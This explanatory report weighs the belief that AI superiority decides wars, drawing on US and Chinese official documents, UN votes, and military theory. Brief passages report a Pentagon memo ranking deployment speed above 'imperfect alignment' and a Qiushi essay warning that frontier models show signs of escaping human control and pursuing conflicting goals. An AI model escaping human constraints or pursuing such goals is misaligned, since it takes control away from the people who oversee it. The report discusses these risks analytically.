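# The belief that AI superiority decides wars, the evidence for and against it, and its effect on national AI investment

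## What a decisive advantage from AI would mean

Many military, intelligence and diplomatic officials believe that the country with the best artificial intelligence (AI) will have an overwhelming edge in war. The belief matters for public spending because it changes how much a lead is worth. If having the second-best AI means defeat, a government can justify spending almost any sum to be first. But if AI helps an army the way better radios or trucks do, the government has to weigh spending on it against other needs.

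Governments are already paying for military AI. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, puts the Pentagon's outlay on its rush to adopt new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article in a US military journal, treats the belief as fact, stating that the United States and China are investing billions "fully aware" that AI will confer a decisive strategic advantage. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

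That money has other uses. The US military buys most of its command software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, as Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out. (Lackey works for a company that sells such software and wants Congress to give it a budget line of its own.)

"AI" is a broad term in these documents. US law applies it to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that federal agencies have been under orders since September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead, with the same legal definition. Most people in AI use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. When a US document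 from late 2026 mentions Super Intelligence, it may therefore be referring to any system that meets the legal definition, such as a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes.

### Useful or decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to settle the outcome of a war between major powers with losses the leading state will accept. Beating a weak army takes a much smaller lead. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AI to widen the gap between modern forces and unprepared ones, which was already plain in the Iraq War of 2003, but to help much less against an advanced opponent. The definition includes acceptable losses because no sane government would seek a victory in which it lost several of its own cities.

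An advantage that is less than decisive, such as fewer casualties or quicker strikes, is still useful and worth money, sometimes a great deal of it. The US military also uses the term "overmatch" for a capability so superior that the opponent cannot fight on equal terms. Overmatch can be limited to one kind of fighting, so an army may have it in night fighting and still lose the war.

Whether an advantage from AI is decisive or only useful depends on how large the lead is, how long it lasts, and whether it affects the outcome of the war as well as single engagements.

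A military lead depends on what the other side has in the field, so even a huge improvement gives neither side a lead if both get it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its account of decisive military advantage on this point. It argues that if AI raises military power gradually, rivals will run their own projects and keep up. It also argues that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage only if military capability leapt suddenly and the leap undermined the nuclear forces that now deter attack.

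Writers use nearly the same words for a decisive advantage but differ on how long it must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes a lead that its holder can keep or even widen permanently. This standard is much more demanding than winning a war requires, since a lead only has to outlast the war. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The three main doctrines* quotes, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough, assuming that AI is by then improving itself very rapidly. Such arguments rest on the idea of a first-mover advantage, a benefit that goes to whoever gets a technology first and that latecomers cannot recover.

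### From the skirmish to the war

An AI lead at one level of war may or may not produce an advantage at the others. The tactical level is the single engagement, the operational level is the campaign, and the strategic level is the whole war and its political aim.

Suppose a small country is fighting to keep a border province. One of its drone units has AI that finds and follows vehicles better than anything the enemy has. In three months the unit wins all forty of its skirmishes along fifteen kilometres of river. Eighty kilometres to the south, where no such unit is stationed, the enemy crosses the river and cuts the railway that brings up batteries and shells. The whole army, including the drone unit, has to pull back and loses the campaign. By winter the government has no reserves left and signs a peace that gives up the province. The unit kept its large advantage to the end, but only at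 the tactical level.

In real wars, too, the stronger side can fail at the last stage, when it tries to turn military power into the political outcome it wants. Weisiger observes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity.

Still, small gains sometimes add up, and much of the case for AI superiority depends on how they do so. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper about controls on AI weapons, describes one way this happens. When a system that costs thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one that costs millions, each loss may be minor, but over time the losses wear down the defender's forces and make the war unaffordable.

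Whether this happens depends partly on how fast an army can replace its losses. An army that has 600 tanks, loses 50 a month to cheap drones and builds 20 a month would run out in 20 months. If it built 60 a month, its tank force would grow despite the same losses. The loss rate depends on force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has through cover, dispersal, training and combined arms (tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft working together). The same drones will destroy fewer tanks if the crews hide and spread out.

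### What military AI does

Most of the military uses that matter for the claim fall into four kinds:

- Analysis of intelligence and targets: software sifts satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted calls and social media posts, and may propose what to strike.
- Planning support: software drafts and ranks courses of action for a commander and works out what each would need.
- Autonomous weapons: these can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", in the Pentagon wording that *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes as the most commonly cited definition.
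- Cyber operations: software finds and exploits flaws in an opponent's computer systems, or repairs one's own before the opponent gets there.

The boundaries between these uses aren't sharp. *Meaningful Human Command* treats autonomy as a spectrum, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) sorts the uses differently, by whether they involve lethal force and how much of the decision a human keeps. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) add logistics and office administration to the list and argue that people should name the particular system they mean, because criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Praise for one system often doesn't apply to another either. Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a single invention such as the aeroplane. So a country can lead in cyber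 operations and trail in autonomous weapons, and there may be no single country with "the best AI".

Analysis and planning software is meant to provide what officers call decision advantage, the ability to sense, decide and act faster or better than the opponent. Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, predicts that differences in decision-making capability and speed "will prove to be decisive". Speed and quality are different, however, and Weisiger treats them separately. Even a perfect target list delivered in one minute instead of one day does not help a commander whose guns have no shells.

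How strong the claim is also depends on how capable an AI its defenders have in mind. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive work. Someone can believe without contradiction that today's frontier models offer a useful edge and that AGI would be decisive.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, distinguishes two ways AGI could upset the military balance. The first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a program so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that it enables a "splendid first cyber strike". The second is a slower shift in who has the advantage in long-standing military contests, as rival militaries adopt AGI at scale. *How Artificial Intelligence Could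 Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) lists four such contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The same country would not necessarily gain the advantage in all four.

### Older ideas that the claim draws on

Military planners have hoped for an advantage from technology before. An offset is a technology meant to make up for an opponent's larger numbers. The United States announced its Third Offset Strategy in 2014. According to an article from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, AI and unmanned weapons were among the technologies meant to preserve the American advantage.

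A revolution in military affairs is a claimed change in warfare so deep that forces organised in the old way lose to those that adopt it. The idea comes from Soviet military theorists of the 1980s, according to a commentary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took up the idea and insisted that technology only makes such a revolution possible. He held that it happens when armies develop new ways of operating and, often, new organisations to carry them out, a condition that enthusiasts tend to overlook.

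Reorganising takes time, which creates an adoption lag between a technology's invention and its effective use by forces in the field. This lag varies a good deal. Regens notes in *Artificial intelligence is transforming the character of war* that as an innovation spreads, some militaries fall behind and others fail to adopt it at all. The lag can cancel out a lead in research. For example, one country's laboratories might develop a system two years before a rival's, but its army might need four years to put it to use. If the rival's army needs only one year, it will field the system first, at the end of year three.

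Nuclear weapons limit a military advantage in a different way. A country has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can retaliate after absorbing an attack, for example with missiles on submarines that the attacker cannot find. While it keeps that capability, an opponent with far better conventional forces still has to fear for its own cities. Aschenbrenner holds that the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. Their disagreement matters because almost any war between major powers today would be between nuclear powers.

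A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a government may see its AI programme as a precaution while other governments see it as a bid for dominance.

### The argument for spending

The reasoning that leads from AI to the national budget has four links:

1. AI improves many military tasks.
2. The improvements add up to victory in a war between major powers.
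3. The leader stays ahead long enough to use the lead.
4. The state must therefore spend to be first.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If AI improves tasks but the improvements don't add up, it gives a useful edge that is worth buying at the right price. If they add up but the lead soon disappears, it may be cheaper to let a rival pay for the discoveries and then copy them.

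The conclusion about spending also requires a premise beyond the three claims before it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the usual one, which is that states with no central authority over them rely on their own strength for security and try to preserve their relative power, so none wants to come second. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished, and every state would do better with mutual restraint that each can verify.

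Mitre reminded the senators that government is not developing this technology. A country might therefore lead in AI regardless of how much its defence ministry spends, or it might spend heavily on defence AI and still have an army that cannot use what its companies have built.

The doubts about each link in the chain multiply. Someone who is 95% sure that AI improves military tasks, and who gives even odds to each of the next two links given the ones before, should put the chance of a decisive advantage at about 24% (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5). Believers can reply that 24% is enough to justify heavy spending, since the risk is defeat by another great power. That is a serious argument, but it would also support heavy spending on anything else with similar odds, including ammunition. A treasury therefore needs to know how far the next billion spent on AI would shift those odds compared with the next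 billion spent on something else.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this reasoning. Controlled tests work best for measuring whether AI improves military tasks. An experimenter can give an AI planner to one group of officers but not another and compare their plans, though this doesn't show who would have won the war. War games add an opponent who reacts, but the players know the losses aren't real.

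Theoretical analysis can show what conditions would have to hold for the improvements to add up to a decisive advantage, or for a lead to last, but not whether those conditions hold. Historical cases can show how long earlier leads lasted and what the leaders gained from them. But no earlier technology did every kind of cognitive work, so a believer in AGI can always answer that these cases aren't comparable.

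Recent wars, including the drone war in Ukraine, provide evidence about both tactical success and political outcomes. But AI's effect is also hardest to isolate in these wars, because it is used alongside drones, artillery and foreign aid. None of them has involved direct fighting between two major powers.

Official documents and surveys of officers are good evidence of what people believe about AI but weaker evidence about AI itself, although the confidence of officials who see classified results deserves some weight. Budgets rarely show why a government spent the money. A ministry may buy AI because it fears losing a war, wants a useful edge, or wants to help a domestic industry. Linking the spending to the belief requires further evidence, such as the reasons officials gave when they asked for the money and what they gave up to get it.

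## What officials say about AI superiority, and why

American officials have made large claims about AI and war for more than a decade, under presidents of both parties. The claims have become bolder over that time, but the arguments for them have not strengthened as much.

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the search for a third offset in November 2014 out of concern that China and Russia had caught up in guided weapons and sensors, on which American superiority had rested since the Cold War. His deputy, Robert Work, ran the effort and put much of his hope in AI, especially software that helps people decide and crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together. Work described the aim as stronger deterrence, reasoning that an opponent who doubts an attack will succeed is less likely to try one. Creating that doubt requires some advantage, but far less than a decisive one.

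By 2021 the tone was more urgent. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, warned in its final report that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or to compete in the AI era. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Work was vice-chair. Three years later the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* defended the belief with historical examples. It said that American security institutions had pioneered radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion to gain a "decisive edge", and had triumphed in earlier periods of technological change. It presented AI as the next such period, in which the United States had to lead. But all three examples are successes, and working out how often a promising technology proves decisive would also require counting the ones that disappointed.

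Donald Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum in June 2026 but kept the aim of leading.

### Orders from the Pentagon and the White House

Pete Hegseth runs the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since late 2025. In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and predicts that AI will redefine military affairs within ten years. The memo sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who must report progress every month.

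Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge brings elite units together with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for managing battles, from campaign planning to individual strikes. Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Two more projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal's goal is "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Project Grant relates to deterrence, but Hegseth's one-sentence description is too vague to show how. The last two are for general use. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

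Most of Hegseth's memo is assertion, as is normal for an order. His argument is roughly that commercial AI is improving very quickly and that the United States has computing power, companies, investors and two decades of combat data "that no other military can replicate", but that none of this helps until soldiers can use it. He concludes that the side that puts AI to use fastest will win, and that the Pentagon should treat the speed of adoption as one of the "decisive variables".

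This is a plausible claim about adoption lag, but it differs from the claim that the country with the best AI wins. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a commentary in The Cipher Brief, makes this distinction in its headline, which names the fastest military as the winner. Hegseth's rules are consistent with that view. He wants troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but a publicly sold model gives an edge only over opponents who can't get it or match it, or who use it badly.

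Hegseth also doesn't explain how adopting AI quickly would lead to victory in a war against a comparable power. The unclassified text doesn't name an opponent or describe a campaign, though its classified annexes may do both.

The belief matters most in one sentence of the memo, where Hegseth tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend. That ranking looks sensible if a short delay could lose a war. If AI offers only a useful edge, a few more months of testing would do little harm, and it would be odd to accept misbehaving software to avoid them. Hegseth doesn't say how he weighed the two risks.

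Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, is more careful about testing. The White House requires quick adoption, but also requires that AI systems be reliable and controllable. It also wants the country to "maintain technical overmatch", which presumes that the country already has it. Yet Trump orders the agencies to close a "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. The United States could have both the overmatch and the gap if foreign officials have even worse tools than American officials do, but the memorandum doesn't compare them.

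Trump also gave the agencies 120 days to produce standard methods for testing national security AI, and told the intelligence services to make foreign AI a priority for collection. A government needs both kinds of information to tell whether it has a decisive advantage, but the White House promised one before these orders could supply it.

### The CIA director and the threat assessment

CIA director John Ratcliffe told an audience in Washington on 30 June that the nation that best harnesses technology "will determine the global future" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He added that, after conversations with the president's advisers, it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

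As evidence, Ratcliffe described three operations. American special forces found Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, less than four minutes after landing. More than 120 aircraft got in and out of Iran in June 2025 before the enemy could respond. And the CIA located an American airman shot down over Iran in 2026. Ratcliffe credited the first two to excellent intelligence and the third to a "technology-enabled search", but did not say what part AI played in any of them. Neither Venezuela nor Iran was a major power. He also cited press reports that a Russian recruit who reaches the front in Ukraine survives for 20 to 35 minutes on average. He attributed much of that to cheap drones, so it is only partly evidence about AI.

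The nuclear comparison is weaker support for seeking AI superiority than it seems. A country gets most of the protection that nuclear weapons offer once it can retaliate, and having twice as many warheads as its rival adds little. If AI worked the same way, the United States would need good AI but not necessarily the best. Ratcliffe may have been making a more specific and testable claim, mainly about cyber attack, since shortly before this remark he warned that a country with unmatched firepower could still lose control of its own command systems.

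The agencies were more restrained in writing. In the annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) states that leadership in AI "provides the U.S. with first-mover advantage", and that the use of AI in targeting and decision-making marks a significant shift in modern warfare. The agencies don't estimate how long the advantage lasts or what it would bring in a war. Two pages later, however, in the section on military threats, they judge that "the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". They point out that armies can't replace expensive weapons quickly enough in a long, intense war, and that both sides in Ukraine develop new measures and countermeasures within weeks. If rivals can respond to an innovation that quickly, being first is worth much less.

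The agencies make a stronger claim about quantum computers than any they make about AI. They write that early developers of quantum computers will give their countries an "extraordinary technological advantage", partly because such machines could break today's encryption.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three years of US threat assessments and finds that AI is nonetheless far more prominent in the latest. In 2024 the agencies wrote about AI's economic promise, surveillance, and the possibility that AI could help China or Russia develop new weapons. In 2025 they highlighted Russia's use of AI against drones and China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

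Intelligence chiefs discussed disinformation at length in 2024, but it is almost absent from the 2026 assessment, which gives more attention to AI. In the two years between, the administration and its party dismantled efforts to counter disinformation. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* warns that an assessment that fits existing policy too neatly risks looking tailored to it. The new prominence of AI is open to the same suspicion, since Trump had already made AI dominance official policy. But the agencies also had good reasons to write more about AI, because the technology had advanced and armies had begun using it to pick targets.

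### Intelligentized warfare, and Chinese doubts about it

Chinese strategists have their own version of the belief, built around what they call intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). They see it as the third stage in the development of armies. Mechanised armies fight with engines and armour, while "informatized" armies connect their sensors, commanders and weapons through networks. In an intelligentized army, AI takes over much of the work of interpreting sensor data, planning the response and steering unmanned weapons. Many Chinese military writers expect the side that understands the battle first to paralyse the enemy's command before most of the enemy's forces have fought.

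Official texts are more measured. China's 2019 defence white paper says only that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that the army should develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. The goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, which American agencies cite every year, comes from a 2017 government plan that is mostly about science and industry.

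The American and Chinese militaries each base their belief in AI superiority partly on the other's, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Chinese strategists studied the Third Offset closely when they were working out their own ideas, and American officials now cite Chinese plans as a reason to hurry.

Chinese officers and defence researchers also publish doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of their journal articles in 2024. The writers worried that the army lacked good data, that its networks might not hold up in wartime, that its testing was inadequate and that opponents could hack or deceive its AI systems. Most of the doubts are about whether the Chinese army can make AI work, so someone could share all of them and still believe that AI superiority decides wars. Officers who write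 about poor data may also be trying to get more funding for it.

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, raised a different kind of doubt in November 2026. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and could even threaten human survival. It also warned of military escalation, because armies are fielding autonomous weapons faster, AI-assisted command leaves less time for decisions, and an algorithm's mistake could quickly widen a conflict.

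Hegseth wants shorter cycles, which 青原's essay presents as a danger. But Hegseth was giving orders to his own forces, while 青原 was writing about global governance and used part of the essay to blame "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs. A Chinese general's orders on AI would make a better comparison, but the Chinese army doesn't publish those.

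It is uncertain how much official weight the warning carries. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may take it as the journal's own view and notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Eleven days later, the editors reprinted the passage in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests they stood by it. In September, before the warning appeared, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic had described.

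The essay still calls AI a strategic technology that is reshaping the balance of power among nations, and ends by likening it to a fine horse that humanity must learn to ride. So the author accepts that AI brings power but doubts that its builders will stay in control of it. If that doubt is justified, winning the race might not give the winner any advantage.

### How governments voted

In February 2026, 85 states sent delegations to A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain, a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The outcome document contained 20 non-binding principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, these include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on oversight "where consistent with national security".

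Thirty-five states signed on the day. By 26 February the total had reached 40, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 document, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Both had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023. The United States also endorsed the 2024 document, but China did not, mainly because it objected to wording about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, Just Security reported.

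In autumn 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi as the five opponents. China did not vote against it. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but its delegation now argued that the resolution risked starting down the "path of creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

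The resolution requested little. Its main practical result was a three-day discussion in Geneva in June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

The American votes are thin evidence of a belief in decisive advantage, although a government that expects to win a race would have reason to oppose limits. American diplomats also objected in February 2026 when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of a scientific panel on the effects of AI, as the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). That panel puts no limits on any weapon, so the objection seems to be to international governance of AI in general. In A Coruña, quarrels between Washington and Europe also played a part, because they had made several governments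 hesitant to sign anything together.

Votes on nuclear weapons are just as hard to interpret, because governments can apparently accept a principle in talks with each other and still vote against it at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN record. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. Yet after Trump met Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

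The middle powers share the belief more than their votes suggest. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. He called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. The description fits only if a country that restrains itself alone ends up at a disadvantage. That would be true of a ban on a winning weapon, but not of a requirement for a clear chain of command, which a competent army would want whatever its rivals did.

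A state can support talks on military AI without supporting limits on it. India (2025) voted for the resolution on military AI, then stated that it accepts no obligations from human rights law in armed conflict, including in the use of AI. The states that push hardest for rules also have interests at stake. The Netherlands and South Korea are unlikely to win an AI race against the United States and China, so rules that bind everyone would suit them well.

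### Why officials lean towards the belief

Military planners have to worry more about underestimating an enemy than overestimating one, because people die and the country may lose the war if they prepare for too weak an enemy, whereas the opposite mistake wastes money. It is therefore reasonable to plan for AI being decisive, even for someone who thinks this unlikely.

Estimates of how likely a defeat is tend to get lost before they reach ministers, though. A planner might put the chance of losing a war to a better-equipped enemy at one in ten and write a paper on how to prepare. Most of the paper would describe the defeat, because that is what the preparations are for. A minister who read it a year later would find a detailed account of the lost war but no mention of the one-in-ten estimate. After a few such papers, the ministry would talk about defeat as the expected outcome. In his memo,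 Hegseth makes this habit official by telling staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Intelligence agencies are investigated when they fail to warn of an attack, but seldom when a threat they warned of never materialises. Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to inquiries into why nobody had given warning. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the main exception, because the agencies were blamed for reporting weapons that weren't there. The missile gap of the late 1950s was another false alarm. The risk of blame for missing a threat should push agencies towards alarm about AI, yet the text they agreed on in March 2026 was milder than what Ratcliffe said in June. Perhaps agencies writing together moderate each other's language. Ratcliffe was speaking alone, and he had reason to sound urgent because he was also defending a reorganisation of the CIA and a drive to complete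 most technology purchases within six months, when they had often taken three years.

Part of a diplomat's or president's job is to sound strong, because allies choose partners and rivals choose their risks partly by what they think a country will be able to do. So a government gains from announcing an advantage whether or not it has one. Trump's promise of an advantage over "any and all adversaries" was addressed to allies and rivals as well as to the agencies. Public statements are therefore weaker evidence of private belief than they seem. Officials may believe more or less than they say, and a government that privately doubted its AI would have good reason to boast about it.

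In his memo, Hegseth also directs the Pentagon's budget reviewers to reexamine the funding of any military exercise that doesn't make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. He wants decisions about which AI tools to keep funding to depend mainly on how much people use them and what they achieve. An officer who thinks AI is overrated now has a strong reason to include it in an exercise anyway, and the unit will then be recorded as having embraced AI despite the officer's doubts.

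Companies profit from urgency too. The commission of 2021 included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which sell computing to the government, and Ratcliffe made the nuclear comparison at an Amazon event. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), written after the summit in Spain, takes this explanation furthest. It blames a mixture of marketing and government boasting for a "fabricated fear of falling behind", and complains that delegates kept praising AI "solutions" without naming the problem. It argues that slow purchasing rules exist partly to give engineers time to find out whether a system works and is safe.

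That last point is good, and Hegseth has no real answer to it. The commentary is weaker when it plays down today's AI as an application of methods that go back to the 1940s, because the age of a method is a poor guide to what engineers can build with it now.

Companies that profit from the belief in AI superiority may still be right about it, and some people hold it without profiting from it. Robert Work was promoting military AI in 2014, before today's frontier models existed. Chinese Party theorists aren't trying to increase Amazon's sales. Some sellers even warn about their own product, as the researchers at Anthropic did, although customers who hear that a product is dangerously powerful also hear that it is powerful. So vendors can't have invented the belief, but they may well have made it more urgent. That urgency is the part of the belief with the least evidence in the American documents.

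Some people also have an interest in finding AI overrated, including officers whose careers depend on tanks or crewed aircraft and the companies that build them. The motives on either side don't settle whether AI superiority decides wars.

Hegseth's memo could help settle part of the debate over whether AI superiority decides wars. He has ordered measures of both AI use and its "mission impact". If his staff compare units that have the software with similar units that don't, the Pentagon will learn how much it improves their performance. Log-in counts alone would show only whether people are following orders to use it.

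## Theory: would AI win battles between comparable armies?

American officials seldom explain how better AI would beat an army as good as their own. Military writers have tried to, and most of their explanations rest on speed, information or mass (sheer numbers).

### Speed

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a cycle in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides, and acts. Officers call this the OODA loop, after the four initials. In *Patterns of Conflict*, one of the briefings in his *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd advised commanders to get through the cycle faster than the enemy. In his charts, reprinted in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), he reasoned that enemy commanders act on a mental picture of the battle. If the battle keeps changing before they can act, their picture is always out of date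 and they lose control of events.

AI could help an army observe, orient and decide faster. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares three designs for an AI-supported headquarters. It concludes that small staffs with AI produce better options faster than large traditional ones, although they still need human experts to check the results. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, the Italian major Vincenzo Gallitelli argues that the naval rule of striking effectively first applies to every kind of fighting. The retired American general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan go further in an essay carried in QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), predicting whole battalions of machines that coordinate without human help, at speeds no person can match.

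Faster decisions help less when an army then has to spend hours moving. Suppose a brigade's staff takes six hours to gather reports, make sense of them and choose a plan, and the brigade then takes 12 hours to drive to its new position and refuel. If AI cuts the six hours to 15 minutes, the staff works 24 times as fast, but the whole cycle only falls from 18 hours to about 12. Even an AI that decided instantly couldn't get it below 12. An air-defence crew would gain much more. If the crew spends 30 seconds deciding and its missile flies for 10, the same 24-fold speedup cuts the cycle from 40 seconds to just over 11.

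A follower of Boyd would say that a lead of six hours is plenty. Over three days the faster brigade completes nearly six cycles to the enemy's four, so the enemy is often reacting to something that is already over. This works if the enemy has to react, but a defender with good positions, full stores and troops in reserve can ignore many of the attacker's moves and respond only to the ones that threaten something important.

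Moving fast can also be dangerous. Russian columns invading Ukraine in 2022 put speed ahead of security, outran their supplies and suffered heavy losses (Biddle 2022, *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*). Weisiger expects supply to hold back even an army with AGI, because firepower between equals is so heavy that no weapon survives for long and the army has to keep replacing its best ones. He adds that many of the benefits of speed will arrive well before AGI. If so, a rival with good AI but not AGI would have much of the same speed.

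An AI might make better decisions as well as faster ones, but opponents can limit the benefit of better decisions by being unpredictable. Suppose a defender has enough troops to guard only one of two river crossings and chooses between them by tossing a coin. Even the cleverest attacker will pick the undefended crossing only half the time. Weisiger makes the same point about the German invasion of France in 1940, which relied on the Allies misreading where the main attack would come. He argues that an AGI might have found the German plan, but that the plan would still have been a gamble.

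The attacker at the river would do much better with a drone that could see which crossing the defender had chosen.

### Information

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American analysts had to review more than 168 hours of video for each target. That overload led the Pentagon to its first AI tools for reviewing video, according to Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. Davis, a colonel in US Army special operations, also explains why such tools can find things that people miss. A tank under a net may be invisible to a camera, but it still gives off heat, disturbs the ground and emits radio signals. Software can combine these clues, which are weak individually. It can also rank what it finds, which matters when a commander has 300 possible targets and 20 missiles.

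The best-known reply is *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. It treats AI as a cheap source of prediction, which means using available data to fill in missing information. When a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever is used with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Cheaper prediction therefore raises demand for data and human judgement. Judgement here means deciding what is worth achieving and which mistakes are tolerable. Software may estimate an 80% chance that a building is a command post, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough to justify an attack when families live upstairs.

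They match this argument to Boyd's cycle. Engines and guns mechanised the acting, digital networks sped up the observing, and AI is now taking over much of the orienting. The deciding remains, and each earlier change put more strain on the people doing whatever the machines couldn't. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to do well at some military tasks and badly at others:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
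|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

War pushes many tasks towards the right-hand column, because the enemy tries to spoil the data. If software recognises howitzers by their barrels and wheel tracks, the enemy can keep the real howitzers in barns and leave drainpipes on old trailers in the fields. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobby group, warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that poisoned data and electronic warfare can turn an army's reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Goldfarb and Lindsay think enemies will attack judgement too, by spreading disinformation, dividing allies and stirring up controversy over civilian deaths. In *Prediction and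 Judgment* (2022), the longer academic version of their argument, they conclude that wars with AI will involve more uncertainty and friction, whereas many enthusiasts expect quick victories.

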